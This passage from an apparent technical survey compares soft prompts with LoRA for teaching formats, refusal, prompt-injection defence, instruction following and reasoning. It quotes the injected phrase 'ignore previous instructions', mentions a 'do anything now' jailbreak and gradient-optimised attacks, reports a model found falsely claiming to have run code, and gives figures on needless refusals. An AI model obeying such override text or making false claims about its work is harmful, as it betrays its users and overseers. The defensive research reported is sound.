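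The clearest results come from a task that should be easy even for a small model. Nordby inserted a soft prompt partway through ordinary text and trained it to make the model repeat a fixed string from that point on. The five-token string was "meowster jones", and the nine-token string was "the great and terrible meowster jones". The table gives the loss per token for Pythia 410M.

| String | No vectors | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
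|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Five tokens | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Nine tokens | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |

A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−L) for the correct token. One vector therefore gave the single repeated token a probability of about 85%. For the nine-token string, one vector gave each correct token a probability of about 6%, and the sample output jumbled pieces of the phrase. With 16 vectors the probability was 57%, and with 64 it was 99.8%.

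Loss also depended on model size. With one vector, the 70-million-parameter Pythia had a loss of 1.81 on the single-token string, more than ten times that of the 410-million-parameter version. This agrees with Lester and colleagues' finding that larger models need shorter soft prompts.

The measure can be misleading when training goes badly. With a threshold of 1, the nine-token string needs between 5 and 16 vectors, while the five-token string needs between 17 and 64. The longer string is unlikely to be easier, and Nordby attributes the result to unstable training. He used a learning rate of 0.001 for every task, far below the 0.3 that Lester and colleagues used, and had too little computing power to train most prompts fully. On a pathfinding task, Pythia 410M did better with 16 vectors than with 64, although the longer prompt could in principle have done at least as well.

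A count from one training run is therefore closer to an upper bound than to the true distance. *The Geometry of Prompting* also found no significant relationship between a soft prompt's length and its final performance on the paper's three tasks. If one vector works as well as many on most ordinary tasks, the count can't distinguish between those tasks. A failure is also inconclusive because, as Nordby warns in a post about *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, a model may still have an ability that no trained soft prompt brought out.

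### What a nearby behaviour means

Nordby's chess experiment shows how better formatting can be mistaken for better ability. He trained soft prompts to predict moves in recorded games. The 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 vectors, by which point its loss had fallen from 2.99 to 0.994. The 160-million-parameter model reached a loss of 0.9101 with 1,024 vectors, but even this model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors were combining mechanisms already in the model to improve surface features such as move notation. He also found that trained vectors can move a chat-tuned model back towards plain text prediction.

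A related measure counts trained weights instead of vectors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares training a random fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour with training all of them. An earlier search had found Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretending to have run code. For this behaviour, training 5% of the LoRA parameters recovered 64% of the effect of training all of them. It recovered none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

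The fraction of parameters trained has to be chosen carefully, because training too few teaches nothing and training too many teaches every behaviour. The method also changes the weights, unlike a soft prompt, so its results don't show what an input alone could bring out.

Kane and colleagues' other results suggest that this kind of distance reflects a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Gemma 3 27B, an instruct model known to express distress in long conversations, needed only 5% of the LoRA parameters to learn to express it readily. Learning to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%, even though a model of that size should already be able to write Greek.

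## Refusing harmful requests

A soft prompt can teach a format by pushing every reply in the same direction. Refusal is harder because the same vectors must make the model decline harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, which may look similar. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

Teaching a model to refuse everything is about as easy as teaching it a format. A single trained word made Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruct model, refuse ordinary questions. A test of refusal therefore has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests too. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones is useful, but one that refuses 100% of both hasn't learned to tell them apart.

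The same trained vectors can strongly affect the model's response to one request and barely affect its response to another, because the attention queries in later layers depend on the request. But they can make the model refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones only if the frozen layers represent the difference between the two.

### What a safety prompt changes

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, looked for that difference in eight instruct models with about 7 billion parameters. They left out base models, which they considered poor at both helping and refusing. They used GPT-3.5 to write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with shared verbs, such as "how to construct a false narrative" and "how to construct a sturdy bridge". For each question, they recorded the top-layer vector at the last input token.

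Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a written safety prompt moved both groups towards the region where the model refuses, without separating them noticeably better. Llama 2's official safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions that Mistral-instruct-v0.1 complied with from 65% to 20%. Llama-2-chat complied with none even without the prompt, which raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

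Zheng and colleagues then trained the safety prompt as a soft prompt, starting from the embeddings of its words. Their method, DRO, first fits a refusal score f to the top-layer vectors. If x₀ is a question's vector under the written prompt and x_P its vector under the trained one, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(f(x_P) − f(x₀)) for a harmful question, and
−log σ(f(x₀) − f(x_P)) for a harmless one,

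where σ is the logistic function. Training thus raises the refusal score of harmful questions and lowers that of harmless ones. Another term penalises changes in directions unrelated to refusal. The table gives averages over the eight models, with plain prompt tuning trained on replies to the same 200 questions.

| Test | Written prompt | Plain prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
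| Complies with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

DRO also cut refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. One fixed set of vectors can therefore reduce both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones in an instruct model. However, the harmless test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, which makes them an easy test. About four fifths of the average gain on AdvBench came from one model, Mistral-instruct-v0.1, whose compliance fell from 62% to 6%.

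Plain prompt tuning could even weaken a safeguard. When Zheng and colleagues appended a string of characters designed to defeat refusals, Llama-2-chat complied with 27% of the harmful requests under the plainly tuned prompt, but with none under the written prompt or the one tuned with DRO.

Zheng and colleagues did not compare DRO with a defence that trains the model's weights. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed soft prompt with LoRA on five instruct models. The paper's own method, also called Sysformer, adds a small trained network that adapts the system prompt's embeddings to each user message. The table gives the refusal gap on JailbreakBench requests, in percentage points. This gap is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused.

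| Model | Written prompt | Fixed soft prompt | Sysformer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 27 | 33 | 77 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30 | 43 | 83 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 70 | 93 | 87 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 7 | 13 | 70 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 70 | 73 | 90 | 77 |

The fixed soft prompt barely improved on the written one. This may be because the vectors must change with the request, but it could also be because the soft prompt was poorly trained. The learning rate was at most 0.0001, compared with 0.3 in the original work on prompt tuning, and training made at most 20 passes over about 130 requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the soft prompt gave exactly the same refusal rates as the written prompt, possibly because training had hardly changed the vectors. The test set was small, with 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, so a single reply changes a refusal rate by more than three percentage points.

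### Distilling a guard model into 100 vectors

Many chat services add a guard model, a separate language model that reads a request and its reply and classifies the reply as safe or unsafe. The service replaces any reply classified as unsafe with a standard refusal. A phone may not have enough memory and computing power to run a second model. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the guard model with a soft prompt of 100 vectors.

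The paper used Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all compressed to 4 bits per weight. It often calls these "base" models, meaning models without a guard, but all four are instruct models.

For each request x, the frozen model samples a reply y, and the guard gives a probability α that y is safe. The combined system would show y with probability α and a fixed refusal r with probability 1 − α. Training the soft prompt P to imitate this system minimises

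L(P) = −α · min(0, log q(y) − log α) − (1 − α) · min(0, log q(r) − log(1 − α)),

where q(y) and q(r) are the probabilities that the model with the soft prompt assigns to the reply and to the refusal. If the guard considers the reply safe, the loss favours the model's original answer. If not, it favours the refusal. Each term stops pushing once the model's probability reaches the guard's. The method needs only a list of requests, because the model writes the answers and the guard supplies the labels.

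Alfarra and colleagues derive this loss from the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They prove that if the distance between the student and the guarded system is D, then their averages on any score between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2D. The theorem is correct but gives little assurance here. The training loss comes from an upper bound on D, and for a long, safe answer that bound is close to 1 even if the student is perfect, because no single long answer is very probable. The theorem then limits the difference to about 2, but averages of scores between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2 anyway.

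The researchers trained on 10,000 requests from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, in a single pass of about 310 updates. They then tested the models on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and used a larger guard model, LlamaGuard3-8B, to judge the replies. The share judged safe rose by about 20 percentage points for Gemma2-2B and Llama3-3B. Training on 5,000 prompts from another dataset, ToxiGen, gave smaller gains. With a jailbreak prompt to play a character who can "do anything now", Llama3-3B gave safe replies 37% of the time before training and 77% after.

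The soft prompt adds less computation than a guard. For Llama3-3B with a context of 512 tokens, generating one token took 6.24 billion operations without protection, 6.80 billion with the soft prompt, and 8.68 billion with a guard.

### LoRA on a tiny budget

Alfarra and colleagues also used the same loss to train LoRA and a steering vector, a single vector added to the output of one middle layer. The soft prompt made both Llama models safer than LoRA did at all seven learning rates, sometimes by more than 20 points. The steering vector made the 1-billion-parameter model slightly safer but the 3-billion-parameter model less safe.

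The experiment supports soft prompts over LoRA under the limits it set, but it doesn't show that they beat LoRA as developers normally use it. To match the parameter count of 100 vectors, the researchers limited LoRA to rank 2 or 3. Storage hardly requires such a limit, since a rank-16 LoRA would still be tiny beside the model. The learning rates ran from 0.0006 to 0.003, and even the lowest is 12 times the rate an earlier study of image tasks used for LoRA. Training for one pass through the data may also suit one method better than another.

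The steering vector, by contrast, had only a hundredth as many trained parameters as the soft prompt. Its failure is weak evidence against constant vectors in general, since separate vectors in each layer did well on mathematics.

The choice of judge had a large effect on the reported gains. LlamaGuard3-1B supplied the training signal and LlamaGuard3-8B did the scoring. They belong to the same model family, so they probably share some criteria for what counts as safe. Alfarra and colleagues repeated the test with Granite-Guardian-8B, which comes from a different family.

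| Model | Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 92.25% | 98.25% | 6 points |
| Llama3-3B | 95.75% | 98.5% | 2.75 points |

The gains are much smaller because Granite classified most of the original replies as safe. The soft prompt still cut unsafe replies from 7.75% to 1.75% on the smaller model and from 4.25% to 1.5% on the larger. It probably did improve safety, but a gain of 20 points depends on using a judge that labeled more of the original replies unsafe.

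Training a soft prompt with reinforcement learning instead of distillation raised Llama3-1B's share of safe replies from 49.75% with untrained vectors to 75%. Without any vectors, the model had already scored about 71%, so most of the gain only made up for the drop caused by adding untrained vectors.

### Needless refusals

The main results include little about how often the soft prompt made the model refuse harmless requests, but an appendix reports this for Llama3-3B, tested on 2,000 requests classed as safe in the BeaverTails dataset. The table shows this result alongside two tests of usefulness, IFEval (counting a prompt only if the model followed all its instructions) and GSM8K (scored without requiring a strict answer format). "TV" and "KL" are soft prompts trained with the total variation loss and with a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

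| System | Refused safe requests | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.25% | 58.4% | 52.5% |
| Original model with guard | 35.9% | not tested | not tested |
| TV soft prompt | 36.1% | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| KL soft prompt | 84.6% | 57.0% | 45.1% |

The TV soft prompt made the model almost exactly as cautious as the guarded system, including its needless refusals. It also lowered scores by about five points on IFEval and four on GSM8K, so the vectors changed more than the model's treatment of harmful requests. That loss may be acceptable on a phone with no room for a guard.

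The KL soft prompt matched the TV version on HarmBench and came closer to the original model on IFEval, but it refused more than four out of five safe requests. This problem didn't show up on IFEval, probably because its instructions rarely touch on sensitive subjects. A developer who tested only harmful requests and general ability could have chosen the KL prompt over the TV one.

The original model's rate of 27% is surprisingly high. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases, which can miscount, and some of the "safe" requests may be borderline. The paper's examples show how hard it is to separate safe requests from harmful ones. In one, a user asks how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago and what obstacles they met. The original model begins a historical overview, while the model with the soft prompt says it can't provide information on illegal activities. Alfarra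 and colleagues present this as a success, but a historian might call it a needless refusal.

The wording of the refusal may contribute to the problem. Safety data often pairs a stock apology with an explanation of why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim found that training on the apologies led models to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot". Training on the explanations alone reduced needless refusals while keeping safety comparable. Alfarra and colleagues trained their vectors towards one stock apology, so it would be natural to test explanations instead.

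Harmless examples in the training data matter even more. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained four vectors to stop three chatbots from giving harmful answers to requests that combine text and images. These were also instruct models, and some tended to begin a harmful answer and detect the danger only later. The method checks the model's internal state every 16 tokens and inserts the vectors into the reply if a small classifier detects harm. When the vectors for LLaVA-1.5-7B were trained without harmless examples, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, less often than with the full method. But the score on general image questions fell from 31.0 to 28.7, and Tang and colleagues say the harmless examples keep the model from rejecting everything.

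An ordinary soft prompt trained on their data had uneven effects.

| Model | Refused harmless requests, before | After | General score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.46% | 3.21% | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| MiniGPTv2-7B | 11.92% | 19.27% | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.38% | 17.43% | 59.0 | 31.3 |

The strongest model lost nearly half its general score. When the classifier decided whether to insert the vectors, Qwen2-VL refused 4.59% of harmless requests and its general score was 55.8. Like Sysformer, Tang and colleagues' method gets much of its selectivity from a trained component outside the soft prompt.

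### Policy patches

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, propose that a company could send customers a small "policy patch" to fix a safety problem before its next model is ready. The patch is a soft prompt of 50 vectors, equal to about 0.003% of Llama-2-7B's parameters. It is first trained to imitate the replies of a safer model that the company has not yet released, then trained with DPO, using that model's replies as the preferred ones.

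For the refusal test, Arif and colleagues used instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmless instructions until it complied too readily. They fine-tuned another copy on refusals and used it as the teacher. The patch had to make the compliant copy behave like the teacher. The table gives the share of 320 HarmBench requests that produced an unsafe reply.

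| Model | Compliant copy | With a written safety prompt | With the patch | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect score here doesn't show that the model refuses only harmful requests. The patch was trained only on refusals to harmful requests, so its training didn't penalize refusing everything, and the study did not count needless refusals. It did measure perplexity, which is low for fluent text, but this wouldn't reveal needless refusals because they can be fluent too.

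For all three models, the patched copy and the teacher have the same perplexity to four decimal places. Identical replies would explain this, but the printed examples differ in wording, so a copying error in the table seems more likely. That possibility makes the zeros beside those figures somewhat less trustworthy.

In the experiments on toxic language, by contrast, Arif and colleagues describe the Llama models as the original pretrained versions. Given the start of a sentence likely to turn abusive, Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic continuation in five tries for 92.5% of prompts without the patch and 18.3% with it. This is direct evidence that a soft prompt can make a base model's writing less toxic, but not that it can make the model refuse harmful requests, because the prompts were sentences to continue rather than requests for help.

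Arif and colleagues compared the patch, a soft prompt, with LoRA only on toxicity. Their LoRA setup was more realistic than the one in the phone study and had about 200 times as many trained parameters as the patch. LoRA reduced the average worst toxicity score to 0.21, and the patch reduced it to 0.24. LoRA was also better with 20% or 50% of the training data. It slowed generation by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch, but merging LoRA into the weights would remove its delay.

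### New tokens against injected instructions

A chatbot that reads web pages or emails faces a different threat, called prompt injection. The user's request is harmless, but the page or email contains an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" followed by the attacker's task. The model should continue the user's task and treat the injected instruction as ordinary text. This also requires selectivity, but the model must distinguish instructions by where they appear instead of by how harmful they are.

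In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added five new tokens to the vocabularies of four instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained only the tokens' embeddings, about 20,000 numbers per model, and placed the tokens at the front of the input. Half of the 51,000 training examples were ordinary tasks, and the other half had an instruction injected into the data. The target reply was always the frozen model's own answer to the uninjected version, so the tokens had to make the model ignore injected instructions without otherwise changing its answers.

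Chen and colleagues used StruQ to train the weights on the same examples with the same loss, so this is the fairest comparison with weight updates in this area. They used LoRA with rank 64 and a learning rate recommended by earlier work. The table averages results over the four models. The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the win rate on ordinary instructions.

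| Defence | Simple injections | Optimised attack | Attacks on tool use | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 29.8% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 48.8% | 5.2% | 29.7% |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 38.4% | 1.5% | 29.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 28.8% | 0.6% | 28.1% |

Five vectors nearly matched the weight updates on simple injections and did the least damage to ordinary answers. They were clearly weaker against the optimised attack, in which the attacker knows the token embeddings and uses gradients to search for text that defeats them. They also did worse on tool use, where the prompts are long and unlike the training data. Most of the tool-use gap comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where 15.8% of attacks succeeded against the tokens and 2.1% against LoRA.

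The trained embeddings were about 130 times as large as those of ordinary words, measured by the sum of their absolute values, and no typed text could reproduce them. Small learning rates therefore worked badly. With one token on Llama 3.1 8B, a rate of 0.01 left the attack success rate at 72%, about the same as no defence, while 0.1 reduced it to 0.5%. This makes it even more likely that the low learning rate in the Sysformer comparison contributed to the poor result there. But large vectors aren't always necessary, since DRO worked with vectors that stayed close to the words they started from.

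The position of the tokens also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained five tokens at the end of the input, every simple attack failed, but the win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 28.5% to 5.1%. A security score alone would have ranked this model higher even though it was much worse at following instructions.

DefensiveTokens do not teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues say that the method doesn't apply when the user is the attacker. Their results do show that new token embeddings can make an instruct model behave selectively. Unlike a base model with untrained turn markers, an instruct model has already learned to follow the user's instructions and usually has a template that marks where they are.

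### Strengthening refusal and creating it

All the refusal experiments above started with instruct models. They show that a few vectors can make a model refuse more often, and in the case of DRO more accurately, when its weights already support refusal. They don't show that the vectors could make up for the lack of that support in other models.

Zheng and colleagues' measurements suggest why the starting model matters. In their models, the frozen layers already separated harmful questions from harmless ones, and a direction in the top layer already corresponded to refusing. The soft prompt only had to strengthen the connection between harmfulness and refusal. If a model did not separate the questions, the same training could do little more than raise or lower the refusal rate for all questions, because there would be no reliable signal to connect to refusal.

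The policy patches probably reactivate the model's existing refusal mechanism. The compliant copies gave unsafe replies to about 70% of harmful requests, but a short written safety prompt cut that figure from 68% to 28% on Llama 3 8B. A few words could hardly have taught the model what is harmful or how to decline, so most of the mechanism must have survived the fine-tuning.

Base models refuse some harmful requests without any refusal training, so they may already have some of the mechanisms that refusal needs. A written prompt can make them much safer, and a long enough soft prompt could do the same, so soft-prompt vectors can certainly produce some refusals in a suitable base model. It is unknown how much training could improve on this, especially for borderline requests. Aligner's safety training provides more relevant evidence than most studies, but Aligner acts inside every layer, not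 only at the input.

A convincing test would use a base model with no assistant data deliberately added to its training, and pairs of harmful and harmless requests built around the same words. It would compare a trained soft prompt with the best written prompt and with a LoRA of ordinary size. A judge from another model family would count how often each method answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. The test would also include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as the history of film piracy, which would have made the KL soft prompt's failure obvious.

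### Leaving the vectors out

Chen and colleagues present it as an advantage that DefensiveTokens can be removed. A developer whose application reads only trusted text can omit the five tokens and get exactly the original model. That makes sense for prompt injection, because the tokens protect the same developer who decides whether to use them.

The person who wants a harmful request answered may also be the one running the model, and so able to remove the soft prompt that makes it refuse. Users cannot leave out the soft prompt's vectors when a company runs the model on its own servers and adds them to every request. But if the company distributes the weights, anyone can load them without the vectors, and so can a phone owner who can get at the model's files. The soft prompt therefore protects against careless use and against attackers who can only type, but not against someone who controls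 the software.

The effect of removing the trained vectors depends on the starting model. An instruct model falls back on the refusals in its weights. For Llama3-1B, this meant that LlamaGuard classified its replies to about 71% of HarmBench requests as safe. A base model that got all its assistant behaviour from the vectors would go back to continuing documents, so an attacker would lose the chatbot along with its refusals. This offers little protection, because a written prompt with a few examples can restore much of the helpfulness without the caution.

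Training a model's weights can make it refuse harmful requests with or without an added token. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-14B whose weights were trained on data in which a special token marks hazardous knowledge. The serving software never supplies the token, and without it the model refused 86.3% of questions on a test of dangerous biology. Typing the token into the prompt did not get around the refusals, which rose to 88.8%.

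Safety behavior stored in a model's weights isn't permanent either. Arif and colleagues made their compliant copies by fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and those copies gave unsafe replies to more than two thirds of harmful requests. But that attack requires training data, computing power and some skill, whereas removing a soft prompt only requires running the model without it.

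## Instruction following, reasoning and long tasks compared with weight updates

Training a soft prompt to make a model use one answer format or refuse in one way is a narrow goal. An assistant must also carry out tasks its training didn't cover and work through problems that take many steps.

### New tasks on a base model

*Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (He, 2024) compared soft prompts and prefixes with weight updates. The starting model was T5-3B, a base model, after the extra training on text continuation that Lester and colleagues had introduced. The study trained each method on 707 tasks, with 100 examples per task, and tested it on 119 new tasks, each introduced by a written definition. The table gives each method's best ROUGE-L score from a search over learning rates and sizes.

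| Trained part | Share of parameters | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 47.8 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 9.6% | 47.1 |
| Prefix, 512 positions | 0.9% | 41.6 |
| Bias terms (constants that layers add) | 0.04% | 41.5 |
| Soft prompt, 8 vectors | 0.001% | 16.3 |

LoRA needed a high rank to come this close to full fine-tuning. At rank 8, it still beat the prefix, scoring 44.8 with about a sixth as many trained parameters.

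The soft prompt's score seems to reflect a training failure. With eight vectors, it scored 16.3 at all five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. If the vectors had learned much, a hundredfold change in learning rate should have changed the score. Even the highest rate was a three-hundredth of the 0.3 that Lester and colleagues used on the same family of models. The paper gives no score for the untrained model, but it is probably close to 16.3. The paper attributes the result to both the difficulty of optimising soft prompts and the variety of the tasks. The experiment can't separate these causes, because a soft prompt that barely trained can't show whether one prompt can cover 707 tasks.

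LoRA also failed with the wrong settings. At rank 512, it scored 47.1 with a learning rate of 0.0001 but zero with 0.001, so the zero doesn't show a limit on what LoRA can do. The prefix results also depended heavily on the training setup. With 64 positions and no extra training network, scores ranged from 1.0 to 35.3 depending on the learning rate, while the same length with the network reached 41.2. The prefix's best score may therefore also understate what the method can do.

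Prompt tuning can improve a base model's results on a narrower task. *LoRA-PAR* (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, starting from an accuracy of 13.3%. After two passes through the data, prompt tuning reached 26.3%, prefix tuning 30.0% and LoRA 31.9%. Some of each gain probably came from learning the answer format. Zhou and colleagues got no meaningful responses from prompt tuning on the same model family, but these gains show that their failure was not inevitable.

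LoRA is also an imperfect substitute for full fine-tuning. In a second experiment, He trained LLaMA-2 7B, again a base model, on TÜLU, a broad mix of instructions written by people and by GPT models. This experiment left out soft prompts and prefixes because they had done too badly.

| Test | LoRA, rank 512 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 37.0 |
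| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 43.3 | 44.2 |
| Questions in several languages (TydiQA) | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| Programming (Codex-Eval) | 19.7 | 33.9 |
| Average | 38.8 | 43.4 |

Nearly all of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from mathematics and programming, so a soft prompt that matched LoRA could still fall well short of full fine-tuning on those two skills. However, LoRA changed only the query and key matrices here, and it might have done better if it had also changed the feed-forward networks. Researchers often suspect that these networks store much of a model's factual knowledge, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that soft prompts and prefixes don't directly adapt them either.

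### The comparison on instruct models

Most later comparisons start from instruct models, which have already been trained to follow instructions, so they skip the hardest part of turning a language model into a chat assistant. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and programming. It reports that LoRA, with 14.7 million trained parameters, scored 80.1 on average. A soft prompt of 100 vectors (409,600 parameters) scored 50.0, and a prefix with 34.2 million parameters, including its training network, scored 45.9.

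The untrained model's scores on the 27 datasets average 56.6, so both the soft prompt and the prefix made the model worse. (The same calculation gives 77.9 for LoRA and 41.9 for the prefix, slightly below the reported averages.) The soft prompt started as 100 random vocabulary entries, and training used a learning rate of 0.00005, one six-thousandth of the rate Lester and colleagues used. At that rate the prompt probably changed little, so the model was answering questions with something close to 100 random words in front of them.

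A shortage of parameters can't explain the result, because training only bias terms took 163,840 parameters, fewer than the soft prompt, and averaged 75.3. Belanec and colleagues acknowledge that they did little tuning of the settings, and conclude that soft prompts are harder to train. Their benchmark is good evidence that prompt tuning works badly with default settings, but a weak guide to how well a well-trained prompt can perform.

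LoRA can also damage reasoning. The instruct model scored 79.2% on GSM8K before further training, and every method lowered that score. It fell to 73.6% with the soft prompt, 69.1% with LoRA and 37.8% with the prefix. The soft prompt probably lost less than LoRA because it changed the model less. Belanec and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning or reinforcement learning may suit long reasoning better than imitating the answers in a single dataset.

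*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a comparison from September 2026, shows how much the settings matter. It used a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to find objects in images from 20 specialised domains, with ten training images for each domain. The learning rate was 100 times that in PEFT-Bench. Scores are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, which measures how accurately the model identifies and locates objects.

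| Method | Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Class names in the prompt | 0 | 10.8 |
| Best automatically optimised written prompt | 0 | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt, 1 to 3 vectors | 7,168 on average | 14.2 |
| LoRA, best of six ranks | 174.6 million | 14.2 |

Despite the tie, the results differed widely between domains. On aerial images, LoRA scored 20.2 and the soft prompt 9.0, while on sports the soft prompt led by 13.8 to 9.6. The researchers chose the soft prompt's length separately for each domain but used one LoRA rank for all of them, which favours the soft prompt. When they tried the recipe on another instruct model, Gemma-4-12B, the average gain over eight datasets was only 0.8 points, and three datasets got worse.

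On medical images, the soft prompt scored 0.0 and LoRA 0.7, while a specialist detection model trained on the same images scored 35.3. Apparently, the frozen model had learned too little about such images for any prompt to help, and ten examples were too few for LoRA to make up for that.

### Reasoning with short soft prompts

*SOFTSKILL* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) turns a written "skill", a document of advice about one kind of task, into a soft prompt. The method starts from the embeddings of the document's first 32 tokens and trains those vectors on correct answers. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, an instruct model (Qwen adds "Base" to the names of its base models).

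| Task | No skill | Optimised written skill | Soft prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved text (SearchQA) | 68.1% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics (LiveMath) | 22.4% | 52.0% | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Questions about document images (DocVQA) | 86.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 87.7% |

The soft prompt solved about seven more of the 124 mathematics test problems than LoRA did. In one measured run, its answers averaged six tokens, compared with 4,422 for the written skill. The model had stopped writing out its reasoning, so the gain isn't evidence that soft prompts improve step-by-step reasoning. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their best results on single questions may partly reflect short, direct answers in the form the scoring program expects.

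Reinforcement learning may give soft prompts a better chance to improve reasoning, since Morris and colleagues found that it can work when very few parameters are trained. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) trains a new soft prompt for each mathematics problem. The model samples many answers, and training rewards those that agree with the most common one, so it doesn't require correct answers to be supplied. For a later problem, the system retrieves the soft prompt from the most similar earlier one and answers both with and without it. If the answers differ, a verifier chooses between them.

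Dorovatas and colleagues report performance competitive with updating all the weights, although each soft prompt has only about 0.001% as many parameters as the model. But their system also uses a verifier and makes two attempts at each problem, so its score doesn't measure the effect of the soft prompts alone. They include the verifier because a retrieved soft prompt sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

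### Gains from vectors that learned nothing

Some of a soft prompt's benefit may come from adding vectors of any kind. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests this with 10 to 20 untrained random vectors, drawn to match the overall mean and spread of the model's word embeddings.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the paper replaced the vectors produced by three published soft-prompt methods with random ones. Accuracy on 500 competition problems was 72.3% to 74.1% with the trained vectors and 73.7% to 75.1% with the random ones. Shuffling the order of the trained vectors made no consistent difference either. However, the model scored 73.0% with no added vectors, so the three methods had produced almost no gain. Two of the methods also train without correct answers, by making the model more certain of its output. The result is a serious problem for those methods, but it is little evidence about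 soft prompts trained on good examples.

The results for base models matter more for chat. The paper used the ChatML template to prompt two Qwen base models and inserted random vectors either before the whole prompt or after the question. The last column gives the result for the better position.

| Model and test | Plain text | ChatML | ChatML and random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 61.4% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
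| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 37.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 52.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 84.2% | 58.3% | 75.9% |

Random vectors raised accuracy by as much as 29 points. They mostly recovered accuracy lost to the template, since plain text without any vectors did about as well or better in every row. The better position for the vectors differed between the two models. The number of vectors was chosen separately for each test, so the reported accuracy with random vectors is somewhat higher than it would be in ordinary use.

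A developer who trains a soft prompt inside ChatML therefore needs to compare it with both plain text and untrained vectors in the same positions. Random vectors don't always help, though. Placing them at the front of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's prompt lowered its GSM8K score from 85.8% to 76.3%.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent has to choose a series of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Tao and colleagues tested soft prompts on three agent tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another instruct model. One is ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores such as cooling a piece of bread and putting it on a counter. The other two involve searching office documents and editing spreadsheets.

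| Task | No skill | Written skill | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 39.6% | 52.5% | 28.2% |
| ALFWorld | 57.5% | 79.1% | 71.6% |

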